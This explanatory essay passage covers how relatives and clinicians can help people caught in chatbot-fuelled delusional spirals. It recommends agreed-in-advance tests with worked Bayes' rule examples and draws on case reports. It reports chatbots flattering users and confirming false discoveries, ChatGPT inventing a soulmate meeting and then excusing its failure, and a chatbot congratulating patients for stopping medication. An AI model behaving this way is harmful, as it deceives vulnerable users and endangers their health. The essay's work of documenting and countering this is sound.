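404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* points out that no handbook exists for these conversations, but clinicians give fairly consistent advice. Hamilton Morrin, the psychiatrist who led the study of the 185 reports, suggests in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that relatives stay nonjudgmental, because a direct challenge can lead to defensiveness and distrust. He also tells them not to encourage or endorse the belief. The therapist Emily Hemendinger, interviewed in Hastings's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2025), warns that telling someone to snap out of it, as Brooks's brother did, will push them further away. Her colleague Michelle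 West suggests telling the person that things seem stressful, that they deserve support and, if it's true, that you have had therapy yourself.

This advice is about how to talk to someone, and it leaves room for evidence. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) describes psychological treatment as a balance of support and "gentle confrontation", which still involves challenging something the person believes.

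Clinicians also want people to use the chatbot less. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, considers this the most important step. Stephan Taylor, a psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, compares the problem to folie à deux, in which one person's delusion spreads to someone close to them. He observes in Gavin's *AI and psychosis* that such cases often end only when the second person gets away from the first. If chatbots sustain beliefs as strongly as the chat logs suggest, a break from the chatbot should help.

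In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma mentions a patient who takes a lot of showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and the same may sometimes be true of heavy chatbot use. In those cases, taking away the chatbot would do little for the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) recommends that clinicians explore a plan with the patient for restricting chatbot access during an acute episode, which seems less likely to start a fight than confiscating a phone.

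Girgis wants relatives to act early because he thinks a delusion becomes irreversible once conviction reaches 100 percent. Early action is sensible, but complete conviction doesn't necessarily put someone beyond reach. Some of the patients whose average conviction fell to 15 percent in therapy had started at 100 percent. Girgis may mean that the underlying illness remains, since he adds that people can do well on medication but stay vulnerable to relapse.

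All this advice rests on experience with other delusions. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) bases its treatment proposals on methods for disorders such as schizophrenia, and adds lessons on how chatbots flatter their users. Taylor had not yet treated anyone with psychosis triggered by a chatbot when Gavin interviewed him. The advice may not fit these cases perfectly. Morrin's team examined 17 early cases and found clear signs of delusional beliefs, but none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking they would expect in schizophrenia. Such people might be easier to reason with than the patients whose treatment led psychiatrists to be careful.

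Some people need urgent care whatever they believe. *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) describes spirals that resemble mania, in which someone works compulsively on a project with a chatbot and neglects food, sleep and other people. The ideas may not be clearly delusional, so if Marta stops sleeping, Tom should get her medical help without first deciding whether her formula is a delusion. The same applies if someone is hearing voices or has stopped taking psychiatric medication. Hemendinger has seen ChatGPT congratulate patients for stopping their medication. In the United States, anyone worried about their own or another person's safety can call or text the crisis line 988. If someone is in immediate danger, relatives should call the emergency services.

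## Checking the belief against outside evidence and other people

When Tom pointed out at lunch that Marta's formula had missed two earthquakes, she did not change her mind. She had never said beforehand what would count as a miss, so she could attribute both to the margin of error. A test she helped design might persuade her, even though Tom's examples did not. Setting one up is a form of re-anchoring, which means tying a belief back to evidence or people independent of the chatbot conversation.

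A check is external if the chatbot did not produce the result, the person accepted the check before knowing the result, and a bad result would be hard to explain away. When ChatGPT told Brooks that his methods had broken real encryption, its report failed the first condition because it was confirming its own theory. The two missed earthquakes meet the first condition but not the other two. Outside checks would still be needed even if a chatbot said only true things, because in simulations by Chandra and colleagues, some users still spiraled when the chatbot only chose which true facts to mention.

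### A test agreed in advance

Suppose Tom and Marta choose a region where an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more strikes on about one day in a hundred. Her formula names a day next month. They write down the day, the region, the magnitude and the public earthquake catalog they will consult, and each of them keeps a copy. If the formula is worthless, there is a 99 percent chance that the day will pass without such an earthquake. Marta thinks that even a correct formula would miss 10 percent of the time, because her tide data are imperfect. She is 90 percent sure of the formula, so by Bayes' rule:

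belief after a miss = (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 0.48

One miss should lower Marta's confidence from 90 percent to 48, and a second miss on another agreed day should lower it to 8. A hit should raise it from 90 percent to 99.9. Tom has to be willing to change his mind too. If he starts 1 percent sure of the formula, a hit should raise his confidence to 48 percent. Marta has little reason to accept a test if Tom would ignore a result that supported her.

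The test works because the prediction is narrow. Earthquakes of that size happen somewhere in the world nearly every day, so a forecast that left out the region would come true whether or not the formula worked.

An excuse added afterward can undo all this. Suppose the day passes without an earthquake and the chatbot tells Marta that friction in a fault often delays one by a few weeks. If she now thinks that a correct formula would miss nine times in ten, the miss lowers her belief only to 89 percent, and ten misses in a row would still leave her at 78. But she had agreed that a correct formula would miss one time in ten, and that figure was supposed to cover everything that might go wrong. The excuse also makes the formula useless for warnings, since it would miss nine times in ten even if it were correct.

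She could even notice the problem before the test. If she plans to count a hit in full and excuse a miss in this way, she can work out that she will end up about 98 percent sure on average. That breaks the rule that a reasonable person can't expect a test to make her more confident on average.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, gives similar advice to people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot. It says they should state a specific, measurable prediction, publicly register the prediction and the planned analysis, and design an experiment that will expose the idea if it is false. Some LessWrong readers objected that plenty of good science doesn't work like this, since Darwin mostly explained existing observations and researchers often learn most by rethinking a surprising result. eggsyntax agreed with much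 of this but worried that readers who had been fooled would claim any exception for themselves.

Both sides have reasonable arguments, and a second test can satisfy both. If Marta thinks friction delays earthquakes by three weeks, she can include that delay in her next forecast.

### A prediction that failed twice

In spring 2025, ChatGPT told Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, that she had lived many past lives and would soon meet a woman she had loved in 87 of them, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026). ChatGPT said they would meet at a bench on the bluffs near Santa Barbara just before sunset on April 27. When Small went to look in advance and found no bench, ChatGPT moved the meeting to a beach a mile away.

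Nobody came. Small asked ChatGPT what had happened. It dropped its persona, Solara, and apologized for leading her to expect something that wasn't true. Then it resumed the persona and said that her soulmate had not been ready. It later promised a meeting at a Los Angeles bookstore on May 24 at 3:14 p.m. Small waited there too, and this time she stopped believing.

The prediction was precise, Small had accepted it in advance, and ChatGPT could not fake a woman on a beach. But she had not decided what an empty beach would mean, so ChatGPT supplied the interpretation. She also says she wasn't ready to give up the hopes ChatGPT had raised. Even its plain admission did not end her belief, though it came when she had most reason to accept it. The second failure may have changed her mind because it made the first excuse look worse; she wrote to ChatGPT, "You did it more than once!"

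Chad Nicholls, a software engineer in Ohio (not the researcher of the same name), had many more failed tests and kept going. ChatGPT had persuaded him that he had found a new way to train AI in empathy, and he spent six months trying to turn it into a therapeutic chatbot. He told CBS News in *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* that it never worked when he tested it. Each time, he asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and it said yes. His profession may have made the failures easier to accept, because programmers expect code to fail and respond by fixing it. He never decided how many failures would make him doubt the idea itself.

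### Choosing a check

The right check depends on what the person claims.

| Check | For Brooks's claim to break encryption | For Marta's formula | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or computational test | A friend encrypts a message and keeps the key, and Brooks tries to read it | They compare a dated forecast with the earthquake catalog | Why the method worked or failed |
| Blind expert opinion | A cryptographer reviews the method without knowing who wants to hear what | A seismologist tries to pick her formula out from four others fitted to scrambled dates | Whether the expert has missed something |
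| Search for prior work | He looks for earlier attacks on the same encryption | She looks for earlier studies of tides and earthquakes | Whether a new idea is true |
| Formal proof checker | It checks a theorem about his changing numbers | No use, because the formula is a claim about the ground | Whether the theorem means what he thinks it means |

The encryption test would have taken an afternoon. Brooks could not read the code ChatGPT wrote for him, but he could have checked whether it recovered his friend's message, as long as he did not rely on ChatGPT's account of the result.

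Getting an expert's opinion is harder, because most experts don't answer letters from strangers. Suppose they ignore 90 percent of letters about real discoveries and 98 percent of letters about false ones. One unanswered letter should then lower a person's confidence that their discovery is real from 90 percent to 89. Thirty unanswered letters should lower it to 41 percent, if each expert decided independently. So Brooks was right to take his growing number of unanswered messages seriously.

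One of the commenters on eggsyntax's post also heard nothing back from experts about a project developed with an AI. The commenter didn't want to post the ideas publicly in case they were good, and decided to write them up for peer review because reviewers would have to make an honest attempt to judge them. Someone like Marta might get an answer sooner from a local university or amateur society. A seismologist she pays for two hours has no reason to ignore her, although she should agree on the fee before she hears the seismologist's verdict.

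Another commenter recommends asking a chatbot to find earlier work on an idea, not whether the idea is new. A chatbot will readily tell someone that an idea is new, but a thorough search that finds nothing is at least some evidence that it is, though it would not make Marta's formula correct. She would still need to open any papers the chatbot lists, because chatbots sometimes invent them. If she finds that seismologists have tried to forecast earthquakes from tides, she can see how they tested the idea and how well it worked.

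A formal proof checker is a program, such as Lean, that verifies every step of a proof written in a precise language. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether they flattered the user. But the checker establishes only that the stated theorem follows from its assumptions. ChatGPT could have defined a kind of number that changes over time and proved that adding two of them gives a third. The proof would pass, but it would have no bearing on whether bank encryption can be broken. ChatGPT could also have assumed a fast way to factor enormous numbers and correctly proved that some encryption is then breakable, but mathematicians already know that this follows. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the theorem and its assumptions, although they don't have to check the proof.

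### Chatbots do make discoveries

Tom would be making a poor argument in 2026 if he skipped these checks and told Marta that a chatbot could not have found what thousands of scientists missed. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, who was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős gave a score to each set of whole numbers in which no number divides another, and guessed that the highest possible score falls toward exactly one as the numbers in the set get larger. ChatGPT proved this after a single prompt, using a formula that nobody had thought to apply to such questions.

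Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) counts this solution as one of two significant ones within a month. The other overturned something Erdős had believed, and the Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem* reports that Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, then improved on the result.

If Tom says that chatbots can't discover anything, Marta can correctly cite Price as a counterexample, and she may then reasonably trust Tom less about her formula. eggsyntax also rejected this argument when a commenter made it, and instead based the warning on how many more people have been fooled than have made a real breakthrough. The post gives no count, but few people who write to scientists claiming a revolutionary discovery turn out to have made one.

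Price's case is more useful to Tom as an example of how to check. Erdős had stated the problem decades earlier, so ChatGPT could not change what counted as success. Price made no grand claims and says he didn't know what the problem was. He sent the answer to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who alerted experts. He also posted it on a public website where anyone could look for mistakes. The experts found the raw proof badly written and had to work out what it meant. Two of them, Terence Tao and Jared Lichtman, then shortened it.

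Brooks also had a subscription, an enthusiastic chatbot and no training. But nobody had stated his problem in advance, and ChatGPT could redefine it every time he asked.

### How people say they got out

There is little systematic evidence on how these beliefs end. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people from one online community who said they had been through a spiral. The Stanford team began in November 2025 and spent 60 to 90 minutes with each person. Participants typically started with practical tasks and came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority. Some contacted outsiders or pursued patents. The team's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, lists rejecting the concerns of relatives and other people as a common theme.

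Participants judged themselves harshly afterward, and the poster quotes one as saying "I was just wrong". Another had tried to get the same chatbot to help analyze the spiral. A third refused to give up chatbots because they were too useful for work. The team had interviewed 15 people by April 2026, but the published findings cover only the first nine. These findings are also not independent of the chat-log study, because Moore and colleagues write that they were interviewing many of the same people whose logs they analyzed.

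News reports give more detail about how individual beliefs ended. The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) describes a man named Thomas, who drove into eastern Oregon convinced he was on a mission.

| Person | Belief | What came just before the end |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Brooks | His mathematics could break encryption | Unanswered letters, then a blunt answer from a second chatbot |
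| Micky Small | Her soulmate was coming to meet her | A second missed meeting |
| Chad Nicholls | He was teaching AI models empathy | A television segment about Brooks, after months of failed tests |
| James, from upstate New York | ChatGPT was alive and needed rescuing | A newspaper article about Brooks |
| Thomas | He was on a mission | Running out of money and sleeping in his van |

None of the five credits an argument with a relative for ending the belief. That doesn't show that such arguments fail, because someone whose family talks them out of a belief within days has no reason to contact a reporter or join a support group. The people reporters hear from held their beliefs for weeks or months, despite whatever their families tried.

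People who never recovered are missing as well. In the 185 reports collected by the Human Line Project, Morrin and colleagues found 30 with continuing symptoms, compared with the eight that mentioned recovery. Those eight are uncertain because, by a strict measure, the clinicians who coded the reports agreed on recovery only slightly more often than chance would explain (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement).

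### Recognizing one's own story

James, who goes by his middle name, had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI and was still planning the rescue when he came across the New York Times article about Brooks. He told Michigan Public that a few paragraphs in, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me". Chad Nicholls had a similar reaction to a CNN segment about Brooks. Dupré reports in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* that Nicholls was struck by how similar ChatGPT's claims to him and Brooks were, and asked himself what the odds were.

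Brooks's story shows how a chatbot talks to somebody who is wrong, so a reader who finds the same praise in their own chat has reason to discount it. This isn't a refutation, because the story contains no argument against sentient chatbots or empathy training and wouldn't help Marta find a mistake in her tidal calculations.

A story also gives the person nobody to argue with. James had no critic to distrust, and he could reach the conclusion by himself and decide whom to tell. When he sent the article to some friends, they replied with sympathy. It probably helps that the story comes from someone who held out for weeks and then changed his mind, just as having a former member present helps in exit counseling. In The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project after a relative's spiral, says that meeting others eases people's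 shame because they see that the rest of the group aren't crazy or stupid.

But nobody has tested this by giving such stories to some believers and not to others, and recognition doesn't always work. The commenter who turned to peer review had read eggsyntax's post while immersed in the project and felt "crushed and humiliated" by the resemblance. The commenter then half decided that the post didn't apply, on the grounds that the AI had only organized the reasoning, and carried on with a sense of dread. Brooks told Dupré that for every email from someone like Chad Nicholls, he gets another from someone still in a spiral who has heard the same story but insists that Brooks was never deluded and had been onto something.

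The stories are also a biased sample, because people whose discoveries were real don't join a support group for people who were fooled. Marta therefore can't learn from the group how often chatbots are right, and she would still need to test the formula.

### The Human Line Project

The Human Line Project runs a support group on the chat platform Discord, with about 400 members according to The Hustle. Early on, almost anyone could join. Dupré writes that some people arrived in the middle of a crisis, posted long, often AI-written messages, and argued with members that their own discoveries were real. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before admitting them. New members then write an introduction, and the group finds that in doing so they quickly see how much their story has in common with everyone else's.

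Some members relapse and return within days. Others read the introductions for a while without posting, or sit in on meetings with their camera and microphone off. The group has people online around the clock, so a member who can't sleep has someone to talk to besides the chatbot. Relatives have a separate channel, because it can be painful for someone whose marriage has just ended to hear a stranger speak fondly of a chatbot.

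Brisson and Brooks say they have the most success with people who have already begun to doubt. This fits the experience of therapists who work with doubts the patient already has, but it makes the group's results hard to interpret. Some members might have given up their beliefs anyway, and screening keeps out many people who would argue. The moderators also find it easier to change people's minds about scientific theories than spiritual ones, since a person can sometimes prove a scientific theory wrong. Marta's formula is a good candidate for such a test, but there may be no test of whether a chatbot has a soul that both sides would accept.

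### When other people agree

Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) contrasts chatbots with friends, therapists and partners, who would typically push back. They often do, but several of Brooks's friends shared his excitement. Their reaction was understandable, since they knew no more about encryption than he did and the chatbot's pages looked impressive. Friends are better able to notice that someone has stopped eating than to find an error in a proof.

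A whole group can also agree with Marta. Nicholls and colleagues describe online "spiral" networks, with participants estimated in the thousands, who use chatbots to explore consciousness and spiritual awakening and treat the output as revelation. If she joined one, she would have plenty of company but no outside check, because the other members also get their beliefs from chatbots. Before relying on someone's opinion, she could ask what that person knows that didn't come from a chatbot, and whether they have ever told her she was wrong.

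People may need time to get used to disagreement. James told Michigan Public that after talking to ChatGPT for so long, he found it hard to have a conversation with any friction in it. He now values the group partly because people there disagree with him and take time to answer.

### After the belief collapses

A check that shows someone their belief is false can hurt them badly. Small sobbed in her car after the first missed meeting and was devastated again after the second. Brooks had suicidal thoughts when his theory proved false, and he calls it the most traumatic thing in his life. He told The Hustle that he went from believing he was a genius saving the world to learning that a chatbot had led him on. Brisson's uncle, who had fallen in love with an AI companion, is recovering and accepts that it wasn't sentient. He is still ashamed, and Brisson suspects that part of him wishes it had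 been real.

Small says the conversations had given her a sense of purpose and companionship, so she lost more than a theory when they ended, and she worked through that loss with a therapist. She now helps to moderate the support group, where she tells newcomers that their feelings were real even if the events were not. This lets them give up the belief without dismissing months of their lives as mere stupidity.

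Tom could try to make losing the belief less painful for Marta by choosing weaker tests. If a correct formula would fail a test half the time and a worthless one 90 percent of the time, three failures in a row should lower her confidence in the formula from 90 percent to 83, then 74, then 61. She would have more time to get used to the idea that it may be wrong, but also more time to find excuses for the failures. We don't know whether losing a belief gradually is less painful. David, the former accountant who thought the Mafia was watching him, lost his delusion gradually and still became depressed.

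Once a test date is agreed, Tom at least knows when the bad news may come. He can plan to spend that evening with Marta whatever the catalog shows, and to do things with her during the rest of the week that have nothing to do with earthquakes.
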